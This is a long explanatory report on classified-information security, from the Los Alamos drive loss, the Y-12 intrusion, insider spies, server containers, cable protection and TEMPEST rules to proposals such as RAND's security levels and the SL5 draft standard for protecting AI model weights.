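Browne (2000), in *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*, told Congress that the laboratory's vaults had always had GSA-approved locks and intrusion alarms. These protect a vault when it is closed. But when the vault was open and attended, authorized people could come and go without anyone logging their entry.

The laboratory also did not have to keep an inventory of its Secret nuclear weapons documents, because the government had dropped that requirement in 1992 to save money. A person could hand one to a colleague within the secure area without recording the transfer. Browne said that shared ownership of the material in a vault meant that nobody owned it.

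The Department of Energy had carried out 19 inspections covering the laboratory's vaults since 1994 without catching the problem. They produced two findings, neither related to how the drives went missing. At the end of 1999, the department gave the laboratory's security its highest rating. The inspectors may well have been right that the laboratory was following the rules, but the rules did not require anyone to record who took what.

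The rules also did not account for quantity. A collection of Secret documents needed only the protection required for its most sensitive item, although Browne estimated that some computer drives could hold more than a million pages. Baker and Hamilton accepted that the documents on the missing drives might be correctly classified as Secret, but argued that putting so many of them on one small device created a different kind of risk. They recommended encrypting such collections and classifying them by their combined sensitivity.

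The laboratory changed the combinations of all its vaults, began logging every entry and cut the number of people with unescorted access to the division's main work area from about 1,300 to 600. It also put bar codes on about 65,000 portable storage devices. Browne was more hesitant about tracking all six million classified items at the laboratory, which would cost at least $60 million to set up and about $25 million a year to maintain. He admitted that tighter controls on programs like this one would not necessarily have prevented the loss, but said they would make it easier to detect someone breaking the rules.

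### Alarms at Y-12

The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee is evidence about responders, not about document storage. Y-12 processes and stores uranium for weapons under separate security rules. It planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, far more than an ordinary contractor could afford.

Before dawn on July 28, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium. They splashed blood on it, painted slogans and hammered on the wall.

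The sensors worked well enough to raise the alarm. But the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of mistakes after that:

- Guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.
- An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera. The intruders appeared in the picture, and the officer did not notice them.
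- Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.
- A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months.
- Officers who heard the hammering assumed that maintenance workers were making the noise.

The sensors raised the alarm, but assessment, communication and response all went wrong. The first two responders got their orders by cell phone, although the site's rules called for radio, which lets a group share information. Officers also told the inspector general that they often learned equipment was broken only when they tried to use it.

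Published accounts give different response times, partly because they measure different things. The Washington Examiner's *Intrusion embarrasses ‘Fort Knox of uranium’* reported that the activists went unchallenged on the site for more than two hours. POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades* reported that they were at the building for 20 minutes before a single guard arrived. Alarms had gone off earlier, when they broke in. The storage rules count response time from the alarm, so if POGO's figure is right, the response took more than 20 minutes and would have missed the usual 15-minute limit for Top Secret material.

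The first guard to arrive did not immediately bring the intruders under control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that guards responded at around 4:30 a.m., expecting to find a maintenance crew. According to the inspector general, the first officer briefly stayed in the patrol vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. The officer then let them move around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor took charge. A contractor's measured response time would have ended when the vehicle arrived, even though armed attackers could have continued after that point.

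#### How much false alarms explain

The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex penetrated by nun* attributes much of the failure to false alarms, many set off by wildlife, which had led the people watching the sensors to ignore alarms. The inspector general was more cautious and quoted a senior official's view that false alarms, together with too many temporary substitutes for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency". The broken camera and the mistaken belief about maintenance workers would have slowed the response even without the false alarms.

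At a September 2012 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), Representative Michael Turner said that local federal officials had received daily or weekly reports of many of the problems before the intrusion, including very high false-alarm rates. Representative Loretta Sanchez noted that the operating contractor had nonetheless received an "excellent" rating for security, which helped it earn $51 million in incentive fees for 2011. As at Los Alamos, little in the official ratings pointed to the security failure that followed.

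The government removed or disciplined several managers and guards after the break-in and put security under one contractor. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that by the following spring, Y-12 had replaced the cameras around its high-security area and set a 24-hour limit for repairing critical equipment. But that June, a driver without permission to enter said guards had waved her through the main entrance.

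False alarms were harder to fix. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that they had increased by nearly 25 percent when Y-12 connected a new, more sensitive alarm system to its old sensors. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up an average of more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled each month. The operators said these distracted them from their other work. The new system had cost more than $50 million, and one review estimated that a complete upgrade would cost about $300 million.

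An office with one alarmed room should have far fewer false alarms than Y-12, so its guards may take each one more seriously. But guards could become complacent even at Y-12, which had a large armed force and some of the most dangerous material in the country, so an alarm and a written deadline do not guarantee a good response anywhere else.

The activists never got inside the uranium building, so the break-in doesn't show how long the building would have resisted an attack. Officials insisted that the activists could not have reached the dangerous material.

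### Losses through people with permission

Most of the best-known American spies and leakers did not need to defeat a lock. John Walker sold the Soviet Union the Navy's cipher keys, the secret settings that scramble and unscramble messages, for nearly two decades until his arrest in 1985. Crypto Museum reports that his handlers gave him a miniature camera to photograph the keys, and that his ring included his son, his brother and another Navy man, Jerry Whitworth. Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI was also spying for Moscow by 1985 and continued, with interruptions, until 2001.

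More recent cases involved leaks rather than spying for a foreign government. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of classified files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group before his arrest in 2023. All five men had clearances, although Teixeira and others looked at material that their jobs did not require. Stronger safes would have done little to stop any of them, because their jobs gave them access.

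A similar case at Google involved company secrets rather than classified storage. Prosecutors accused Leon Ding, who was indicted in February 2025, of using access Google had given him to upload more than 1,000 of its confidential files, including AI secrets, to a personal cloud account over about a year (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

#### What the Defense Department counted

The most systematic public figures come from a research center that the Defense Department set up in 1986 in response to the Walker case. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, about three a year. The center collected the cases from published sources and coded details such as each person's job, clearance, motives and method.

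Of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, three-quarters succeeded in passing information, and the authorities caught the rest before they could. Sixty percent volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy, and 68 percent received no payment. Money was still the most common motive, at 28 percent, but it was more common among earlier spies.

These figures count people rather than losses from safes, so Walker's many years of spying count once, as does a failed attempt. They cover five types of offense, including export violations and trade secret theft, in which the information may never have been in approved storage. Classic espionage, the passing of controlled national security information to a foreign government, fell from 94 percent of cases in the earliest group to 78 percent in the latest, and a growing share of offenders had no clearance.

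The figures are even less useful for comparing insiders with burglars. Herbig counted only Americans, so a Russian officer who broke into a safe in Virginia would not appear, even if the FBI knew about it. The count also leaves out anyone not identified in published sources. It shows that insiders are a serious and persistent danger, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of all losses they cause.

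The prevalence of insiders could be a sign that storage works. If safes and alarms are hard to defeat, a foreign service will look for someone who can open them legitimately, as the KGB did for Orly. But it might prefer insiders even if the safes were weak, because an insider can choose the best documents, explain them and bring more next month, while a burglar gets only what is in one drawer on one night. Herbig pointed out that foreign governments can now also steal information directly from computers over networks, without a burglar or a recruit.

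### What a discovered loss sets in motion

The duties after a loss depend on somebody noticing it, so a surreptitious entry that leaves no trace may go unreported. Under section 2001.48 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding*, anyone who knows that classified information has been lost or disclosed, or may have been, must immediately report it to a designated official. An employee who finds a safe unlocked therefore does not need proof that anyone looked inside before reporting it.

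The agency must then inquire into what happened, correct the weakness and determine how badly the loss has damaged national security. If the information came from another agency or a foreign government, the agency must tell the originator which of its secrets are affected, because the originator may be the only one who can change them, for example by rewriting a war plan. The agency normally does not tell foreign governments about the security weakness that led to the loss, presumably so that nobody else can exploit it.

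Agencies must also coordinate with the Justice Department on cases that might lead to criminal charges. They must tell ISOO about certain violations that are reported to congressional oversight committees, might attract significant public attention, involve large amounts of classified information or reveal a possible weakness in the whole system. The section does not require them to tell ISOO about every missing document, so these reports would not give ISOO a complete count of losses.

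Agencies can add their own deadlines. At Los Alamos, staff had to report a missing item to two senior officials within eight hours. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until May 30, when they had confirmed that a sister laboratory did not have them. The laboratory's management rejected this argument, with good reason. While staff search without reporting the loss, a thief has time to copy a drive, and the theft becomes harder to trace.

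Fear of punishment makes such delays more likely. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that employees could report mistakes without undue reprisals. Browne also warned that fear keeps people from reporting their own mistakes, and said he would be suspicious if an organization of 8,000 people reported only a few incidents. Los Alamos had averaged about 40 a year, most of them minor and reported by the staff themselves. Yet Browne had also set a goal of zero violations, and had dismissed three people and suspended four since becoming director. Despite his encouragement, the dismissals might have discouraged an employee who had just lost something important from reporting it.

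#### Repair under uncertainty

An agency often has to decide what to change before it knows whether anyone has stolen the secret. Investigators at Los Alamos never found out whether anyone had. A change is worthwhile if the chance that an adversary has the information, multiplied by the harm the change would prevent in that case, exceeds the cost of the change. If the preventable harm is 50 times the cost, a 3 percent chance of theft justifies the change.

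This is why agencies change a safe's combination after any possible disclosure. The change takes only a few minutes, so they don't need to wait for proof. Knowing about a loss can be very useful for one secret and almost useless for another, because its usefulness depends on how much harm the owner can still prevent. That amount may be small even when the total harm is enormous.

### A key, a plan and a design

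The loss of a cipher key is the easiest of the three to repair. Once the owner knows that somebody has copied the key, both ends of the line switch to a new one, and the old key won't unlock future messages. Messages already sent under the old key may remain exposed if the thief recorded them. Suppose a key is in use from the first of the month, a spy copies it on the 10th, and the owner replaces it on the 12th. An enemy who had recorded all the traffic could read about 11 days of messages, most of them sent before the theft. If nobody noticed the theft, the enemy could read the whole month's messages.

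Regular key changes limit the damage from a single unnoticed theft. They were not enough against Walker's ring, which kept supplying new keys, so the Navy also needed to find the people involved.

A war plan takes more work. Planners can choose a different date, route or target, but they can't change the terrain or quickly replace an army, and the enemy will still have learned which forces are available and how the planners think. Rewriting the plan might take months, and other plans may depend on it. But if the owner learns of the theft secretly, from a defector for example, the owner can appear to keep the old plan while preparing a different one, and the theft could then hurt the thief. This won't work if the thief tore the door off the safe, because the thief will know that the owner has discovered the theft.

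Sometimes repairing the damage means moving people to safety. Ames and Hanssen betrayed Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States. A warning before arrest might have let these officials escape. The Soviet government executed several of them.

The owner of a stolen weapon design can repair only some of the harm. If the thief finds a weakness, such as a way to jam a missile's guidance, the owner can redesign that part, perhaps over several years and at great expense. But a thief who wants to build the weapon can keep using the stolen design, whatever the owner changes in its own version. Baker and Hamilton feared this second kind of harm from the Los Alamos drives, which they said could help a hostile group or state develop a nuclear weapon. The laboratory could change its combinations, log its visitors and label its disks, but these measures could not recover any copy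 that somebody had already made.

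## Protecting classified computers that are running

A locked cabinet for papers or an unused hard drive needs no openings. A computer left running overnight needs electricity, cooling and usually a network connection, so its safe must have openings, and information can leave through the network cable even when the safe is locked. Agencies have adapted safes to hold running computers, and they rely on separate rules for everything the safe can't stop.

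### A safe with cables and fans

An information processing system (IPS) container is a safe adapted to hold running computers. The DoD Lock Program's *Information Processing System (IPS) Containers* describes it as a modified Class 5 container for the "closed-door, unmanned on-line operation" of computers, network servers, workstations and encryption equipment. An office can lock the container in the evening and leave the machines running inside.

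GSA's 2004 specification requires the vents and the cable entry to meet the same Class 5 ratings as the rest of the cabinet. Manufacturers may add a separate opening for power lines, up to one inch across. They may also make threaded holes on the outside for attaching a junction box over the cable entry. These holes must stop short of the interior, and steel plates behind them keep an intruder from getting in through them.

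GSA's label on the door includes the words "Not for the storage of hard copy materials", meaning paper. The specification gives no reason, but GSA may have worried that someone could pull a sheet of paper through a gap too small for a server. Will-Burt, one of five manufacturers on GSA's list of approved IPS containers, nevertheless advertises its model for classified documents as well as computer equipment in its brochure, *GSA Approved Security Containers*. A buyer should follow the label, because an office that relied on the brochure could be storing papers improperly even though the safe is approved.

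### Space, weight and heat

NAVFAC's *Class 5* lists four standard sizes of IPS container. Equipment height is in rack units of 1.75 inches. The last column is an estimate of the heat one fan could remove at the minimum airflow if the air left the container 20°F warmer than it entered.

| Size | Rack width | Equipment height | Outside height × width × depth | Shipping weight | Minimum airflow per fan | Heat removed per fan |
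|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 19 in | 13 units | 34 × 26 × 46 in | 1,080 lb | 105 cubic ft/min | 0.7 kW |
| II | 19 in | 26 units | 56 × 26 × 46 in | 1,590 lb | 230 cubic ft/min | 1.5 kW |
| III | 23 in | 13 units | 34 × 32 × 46 in | 1,200 lb | 230 cubic ft/min | 1.5 kW |
| IV | 23 in | 26 units | 56 × 32 × 46 in | 1,680 lb | 400 cubic ft/min | 2.5 kW |

The estimate uses a standard engineering formula, in which heat in BTU per hour is about 1.08 times the airflow in cubic feet per minute times the temperature rise in degrees Fahrenheit. One kilowatt is 3,412 BTU per hour.

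GSA limits the weight of an IPS container to 250 pounds per square foot of its base. The limit excludes the equipment inside, so the owner must check whether the floor can bear both. A size IV container has a base of about 10.2 square feet and could weigh up to about 2,550 pounds empty.

Will-Burt's container has a heat exchanger, which cools the equipment without letting in outside air. Its capacity is 5,100 BTU per hour, or about 1.5 kilowatts. That might be enough for two or three busy office servers, so a container like this can reach its cooling limit long before it is full.

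#### Comparison with AI servers

Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight AI processors, is ten rack units high, short enough for even the smaller containers. But it draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's specification. Nearly all of that becomes heat, almost ten times what Will-Burt's heat exchanger can remove. In theory, six fans at the size IV minimum airflow could remove it. GSA lets the buyer specify the cooling, so it might be possible to order a container that could run one of these servers.

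Companies run the largest models on much bigger machines. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, joins 72 processors in one rack and needs about 120 kilowatts, 80 times the capacity of Will-Burt's heat exchanger. Removing that heat would take about 19,000 cubic feet of air per minute, the output of 47 size IV fans, so Nvidia cools most of the rack with liquid instead. GSA's 2004 specification allows for vents, fans, blowers and self-contained air conditioners, but not for coolant pipes through the steel. The rack also would not fit, because its computing and switching trays alone take up 27 rack units and the largest standard container holds 26.

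A manufacturer could try to build a larger container with protected pipes. GSA would have to test it, since each cabinet size needs its own evaluation. Until then, IPS containers suit smaller jobs, such as protecting the equipment that holds encryption keys. A switched-off drive holding a model's weights would fit easily, but the computers running a large model need a protected room.

#### What a room adds and loses

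Rooms have no comparable limit on size. SCIFs can be as small as a shipping container or fill an entire building, and they cost an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. At those prices, 10,000 square feet would cost $3.5 million to $10 million. A hall full of AI servers would also need far more power and cooling than the offices and workshops the estimate mainly describes.

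A container's steel has been tested, but the walls of a room may never have been. Moving computers from containers to a room also removes some protection against insiders, because each container has its own combination, while anyone allowed into a room of open racks can reach all of them unless the owner locks the racks separately.

Since January 2026, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). They don't have to wait for an official, but they may be judging rooms they are in a hurry to use.

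ODNI has also been drafting a standard for data centers that handle compartmented intelligence. ISOO's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting* (2025) records a description of the work by Tessa Dutko, an ODNI security policy officer, in May 2025. Cloud companies had told ODNI that parts of the draft would be very hard to meet, and they wanted to be able to depart from it where they had other safeguards. Their objections suggest that rules for office-sized SCIFs are not easy to apply to large computing halls.

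### Cables

A spy can steal classified data without opening a safe by tapping a cable that carries the data out of the protected area. The owner can protect against this either by encrypting the data before it leaves the area or by guarding the cable along its whole length.

Encryption is usually simpler over long distances. If the National Security Agency (NSA) has approved the encryption for classified data, the cable can run through public places, because anyone who tapped it would collect only scrambled data. An owner can put the encryption device in the same IPS container as the server, so that no readable data leaves the container.

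Unencrypted classified data may cross a less secure area only through a protected distribution system, which is a cable with enough physical protection to make secret tapping difficult. Some systems run the cable through a hardened carrier, such as a metal pipe with sealed joints, which staff inspect for signs of tampering. Others use an alarmed carrier, which has sensors that detect disturbances, or keep the cable under continuous observation.

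If a hardened carrier has no alarm, a break-in can go unnoticed until the next inspection, as it can with a safe that somebody checks every few hours. An intruder who taps the cable just after a weekly inspection could collect a week of traffic before anyone sees the tap. The loss may be larger than from a safe, because new secrets keep passing through the cable.

The rules for protected distribution systems come from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that sets standards for government systems handling classified information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires agencies that own or operate such systems to comply with the committee's directives and standards. The committee may also direct an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The National Law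 Review noted that NSA can issue emergency directives requiring immediate action, and it advised contractors to review their contracts and incident plans. Acting quickly makes sense for software, because attackers could exploit one weakness in many places at once.

### Authorized accounts

Encryption and metal pipes protect data as it travels through the cable. They don't stop a thief at the other end who has a valid account, or an attacker who has taken over the server and is sending files through the normal connection.

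The main safeguard against this is authorizing each information system, which officials have traditionally called accreditation. Before a system may handle classified information, its owner documents who can have an account, what each account can do, which actions the system logs and how users may copy data out of it. Assessors check these controls, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For most defense contractors, that official works for DCSA.

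In March 2026, DCSA reported about 4,550 active classified systems at contractors. Assessing and authorizing a system took 64 days on average, within DCSA's 90-day limit. An authorization depends on people continuing to operate the system as they promised, so DCSA also conducts more demanding inspections using a US Cyber Command method. It planned 60 of these for fiscal year 2026, according to ISOO's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). Unless each inspection covers dozens of systems, most systems will not be inspected this way that year. DCSA prioritizes connections to the Secret-level network SIPRNet that have not earned a moderate or low risk rating in the past two years.

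Disconnecting a system from the internet removes many ways to steal from it, but some commercial programs must contact their maker online to confirm that the customer has a license. Leonard Moss, an industry representative, told the March NISPPAC meeting that companies approved for "trusted download", a controlled way of moving unclassified files out of a classified system, could handle this. He said companies without that approval needed more guidance. Each such transfer gives a dishonest employee or malicious software a chance to hide secrets in a file that looks harmless.

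DCSA is also trying to reduce what contractors keep on site. It has announced a design for shared classified computing in which the contractor's office stores no data. A burglar there would find much less to steal. But the provider still stores the information alongside other customers' information, and someone with a stolen account could reach it.

### Encrypted drives and lighter rules

Strong encryption also protects the data on a stolen drive if the key is kept somewhere else. The government can therefore let people handle some encrypted devices under lighter rules than the data would otherwise need, provided the devices are switched off.

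NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program combines two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Its design for stored data protects a device while it is off, or before a user has logged in through both layers. The official responsible for the system decides how people must handle the device in that state. The official may not require them to lock it in a safe, but they must still keep track of it, because someone who took it for an hour could alter it to record the password, return it and wait for the owner to log in.

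Encryption stops protecting the data when an authorized user unlocks the drive. To use the data, the computer must decrypt it and keep the key available, usually in its memory. An intruder who reaches the machine while the drive is unlocked may be able to copy the data without breaking the encryption. A server that answers requests around the clock is almost never off, so its owner can rarely use the lighter rules for powered-off computers.

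Commercial Solutions for Classified also covers connections to classified networks. Some contractors who work at government sites have portable kits for reaching SIPRNet, and Moss reported that they increasingly use them at home. Moss asked for permission to use the kits in unclassified parts of companies' approved buildings, under company supervision. It seems odd to allow connections from a private house but not from a guarded office, but the obstacle appears to be a limit on DCSA's authority rather than a judgment that houses are safer. A Defense Department official hoped to resolve the problem before the committee's next meeting.

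#### Erasing a drive

Encryption still matters when a drive is no longer needed, because overwriting a file on a solid-state drive may not erase it. These drives, which store data in memory chips, spread what they write across many cells to reduce wear, so the old copy may survive in a cell that the computer can no longer address. Industry representatives complained in 2025 that no approved procedure existed for cleaning these drives after a "spill", when classified data ends up on a system not authorized to hold it. Replacing a company's network storage after a single spill can cost millions of dollars.

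By March 2026, the Energy Department had settled its procedures, but progress at the Defense Department had stalled. The government owner of the spilled data decides whether a company may clean the drive or must destroy it. If the drive had encrypted everything from the start, destroying every copy of the key would make the data unreadable within seconds, but the company would still need permission to reuse the drive.

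### Radio signals

Every running computer gives off weak electromagnetic signals, and some of them vary with the data it is processing. An eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver might pick these up from outside the room. TEMPEST is the government's code name for controlling such signals. Agencies can buy equipment that leaks very little, or put ordinary equipment in a shielded enclosure. In open space, doubling the distance from the computer also cuts a signal's power to a quarter, so a computer in the middle of a large fenced base may need less shielding than one beside a rented office.

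The steel of an IPS container may block some of the signals, but GSA's 2004 specification contains no test for this. Cables can also carry signals out through the container's openings. A Class 5 label is therefore not evidence of radio shielding.

According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the two documents that designers of shielded rooms cite most are the SCIF technical specifications and an NSA specification, NSA 94-106. The latter calls for 100 decibels of attenuation over much of its frequency range, which means the shield lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. A badly fitted door can greatly weaken the shielding because radio waves can leak through narrow gaps.

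Not every SCIF needs that much. A specialist called a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews each project and recommends countermeasures. Phil Chance, whose company helps clients build SCIFs, wrote in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says* that there are too few of these specialists and that their advice varies from project to project. Chance has a commercial interest in the subject, but other companies have also complained of the shortage. At the May 2025 meeting, industry representatives asked the government to accept tests by qualified specialists hired by the companies. The CIA replied that it does not test at all, and accredits a room if the company builds it to the agency's standards. This saves time, but a construction mistake that only a test would reveal could remain for years.

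Agencies have also disagreed about whether to shield every SCIF. In November 2022, the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered shielding on all floors, ceilings, walls, windows and doors, even in SCIFs already in use. It withdrew the order four days later but warned that future projects should plan for shielding. In July 2023, the Navy required shielding in all its new SCIFs and any it renovates. A presentation by NAVFAC Far East (2024) lists a separate Navy letter on radio countermeasures among the policies builders must consult.

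### The 2025 update to SCIF requirements

Reports of a 2025 "update" combine a deadline for old SCIFs to meet existing standards with a revision of those standards that was still unfinished in mid-2026.

In January 2025, the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued a memorandum ending the exemption for older SCIFs, which made up at least half of the total. Their owners were to complete upgrade plans by the end of 2025 and faced a 2028 deadline for the work itself. According to Dutko, who gives the clearest official account, the memorandum required old rooms to meet standards that already applied to new ones and did not introduce a new shielding rule.

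ODNI was separately preparing to revise all 14 chapters of the technical specifications. The plans included a more uniform TEMPEST review and a new policy on how TEMPEST specialists should work with the teams that search for hidden surveillance devices. Dutko expected most of the related policies by the end of 2025.

Stolley and colleagues reported a universal shielding requirement in October 2025, but Dutko announced no such requirement. These lawyers may have been describing drafts, or the requirements of particular agencies such as the Navy.

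#### Whether the shielding is worth the cost

Industry representatives were still waiting for the revised standards in March 2026. Chris Stolkey told the NISPPAC meeting that the government's draft tool for assessing TEMPEST risk seemed to rate everything as high risk. Stolkey suspected that most senior security managers would spend an extra million dollars on insider threats, cybersecurity and supply chains before TEMPEST.

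Companies would have to pay for much of the rebuilding, so they have a reason to play down the danger. But Stolkey's suggested priorities fit the public record, in which people with authorized access caused most known losses. That record may miss many cases, though, because intercepting a radio signal, like surreptitious entry, leaves no damage. Fisher attributed the January memorandum to China's and Russia's growing skill at intercepting communications. The government may have classified evidence of this, but companies that haven't seen it can't easily judge how much shielding they need.

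#### What remains of the deadline

After the center withdrew its requirement for upgrade plans in May 2026, Cushman & Wakefield expected individual agencies and programs to determine when upgrades happen. The 2028 deadline is therefore best treated as a target, though some agencies may still enforce it. Cushman & Wakefield also warned that existing SCIFs would not be exempt from the revised standards.

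A SCIF that can't meet the standards may get a waiver. ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs*, the text of the directive, requires a statement of the mission need and of each departure from the rules. Only SCIFs accredited without a waiver are automatically available to other intelligence agencies.

Owners of old SCIFs must now decide whether to rebuild before they know the final rules. Cushman & Wakefield says planning, construction and accreditation usually take 12 to 24 months or longer. A company that started in mid-2026 might finish by mid-2028, but if the revision appeared in the meantime, it might have to open up its new walls to add shielding. Waiting would avoid that risk, but the company could lose classified work if an agency insisted on the original date.

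## Proposals to apply these rules to model weights

Most proposals for protecting model weights borrow from the rules for SCIFs and make little use of the rules for safes, since the computers that run a large model do not fit in a safe. The proposals differ mainly in the government's role. One would have federal agencies build and guard the data centers, while the most detailed draft would let AI companies build and approve their own SCIF-like rooms.

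### Where the idea came from

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels for AI companies, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs. At SL3 it can also withstand criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and at SL5 it could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, seven of which involve unauthorized physical access, from hiding a small device in a building to a military takeover.

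For SL5, RAND called for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret information and SCI. It added more guards, supervised access for everyone, and storage on a network with no outside connections. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called for AI researchers to work inside SCIFs too in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, explained in *Security*, a talk given that May, why such methods might not suit AI companies. She said that clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, strict compartments would slow research, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. She wanted to adapt government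 practices where possible and invent new ones where necessary. She informally estimated that most leading companies were then finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's first author, Sella Nevo, proposes a much larger role for the government. The Defense or Energy Department would lead the construction of SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories, and the Defense Department would handle physical security. Every three months, intelligence and military agencies would also attack important AI systems as an exercise, using methods that include physical break-ins. These exercises could show how long a building actually delays intruders.

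### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026. It supplements SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only measures that companies must begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering chips with new security features. It is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though not every contributor necessarily endorses the result.

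The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They would spend years on the theft, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state built over decades. GSA's container tests, by contrast, represent an attack by two people with 150 pounds of tools.

The draft is meant to protect "covered models", their inputs and outputs, and secret research. Each company decides which models are covered by setting its own capability thresholds. The draft is mainly intended for companies close to automating AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could reasonably keep that model off the internet.

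#### Red Zones

Everything connected to the protected network must be in a Red Zone, a space built to the construction rules for SCIFs. Researchers could use the network from an office in San Francisco instead of relocating, but their desks would also have to be in a Red Zone, with no wireless devices and almost always no windows.

| | SCIF in the United States | Red Zone in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
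| Who approves it | Government accrediting official | Company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Who may enter unescorted | People with access to compartmented intelligence | People at the company's highest vetting level, with two present |
| Response time, closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Response time, open storage | 15 minutes with security-in-depth, 5 without | 5 minutes |
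| Radio shielding | Depends on a review of the project | Required |
| Protected cables | For unencrypted data | For all traffic from a Weight Enclave, even if encrypted |

Companies would adopt only a subset of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether a company is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and AI systems acting on their own. Thiergart and colleagues do not list the requirements in each subset, so two companies could build quite different rooms and both claim to follow the standard. For example, the draft includes soundproofing, but weights cannot be overheard, so a company worried only about weights might reasonably leave it out.

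The draft's five-minute deadline for open storage matches the stricter rule for SCIFs abroad, even though Red Zones must have security-in-depth, which would qualify a domestic SCIF for the longer limit. Thiergart and colleagues do not explain the difference, and may have left out the exception when they summarized the SCIF rules.

They are less strict about delay. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and every entrance must have a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in. But the draft sets no minimum time for which this enclosure must resist an attack, so *D* is unknown in the condition *D* − *E* > *R*, even though the draft sets *R*. A company could choose one of the reinforced wall designs that the SCIF specification associates with five minutes of forced entry, but the draft does not require it.

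#### What closed storage could mean for running chips

Like the SCIF rules, the SL5 draft defines closed storage as storage in GSA-approved containers. Thiergart and colleagues do not apply this definition to weights in use, so it is unclear which deadline covers a hall of running chips.

On a literal reading, the five-minute deadline applies, because the weights are in the chips' memory and the racks are too large and too hot for any standard IPS container. At 72 processors per rack, 10,000 processors would fill 139 racks. The hall might also contain many copies of the weights, because each group of chips that runs the model separately needs its own copy.

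A company that wanted the longer deadline might argue that something else, such as a shielded rack, serves as the container. The draft already requires these racks for computers in a Weight Enclave that process covered models. But their 100-decibel rating measures how well they block radio signals, so a rack could meet it and still be quickly forced open with a crowbar.

The chip is a better candidate. Under the draft, weights would arrive at the processor encrypted, and only the processor would decrypt them. It would also be protected against tampering, and might erase its memory when it detected an attack. If this worked, an intruder who stole a whole rack could not read the weights, and a slower guard response might be acceptable. But the draft leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment and does not require testers to attack the chip for a fixed number of man-minutes. Thiergart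 and colleagues also note that current commercial AI chips fall short of their requirements, and that the chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

Closed storage makes most sense for weights that nobody is using, such as a backup on a switched-off drive.

Another difficulty is the draft's two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone "at all times". This probably means that nobody may be inside alone. If it means that two people must be there day and night, the room is never unoccupied, so closed storage never begins and the motion detectors are never switched on.

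#### Company officials and private vetting

The company's own security officer decides whether a Red Zone meets the standard. The officer would know the site well but would be under pressure to approve an expensive data center that earns nothing while idle. Thiergart and colleagues ask in their appendix whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Some defense contractors can now approve their own open storage areas too, but DCSA still supervises them.

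Private vetting replaces security clearances. The company assigns each job one of five sensitivity levels, and everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's background questionnaire. The company may check the answers only against sources that private employers can lawfully use. For jobs at the two highest levels, it also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

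Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but are not sure it is strong enough against the attacker they assume. Companies may need the government to share information or grant new legal powers. It is also unclear how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.

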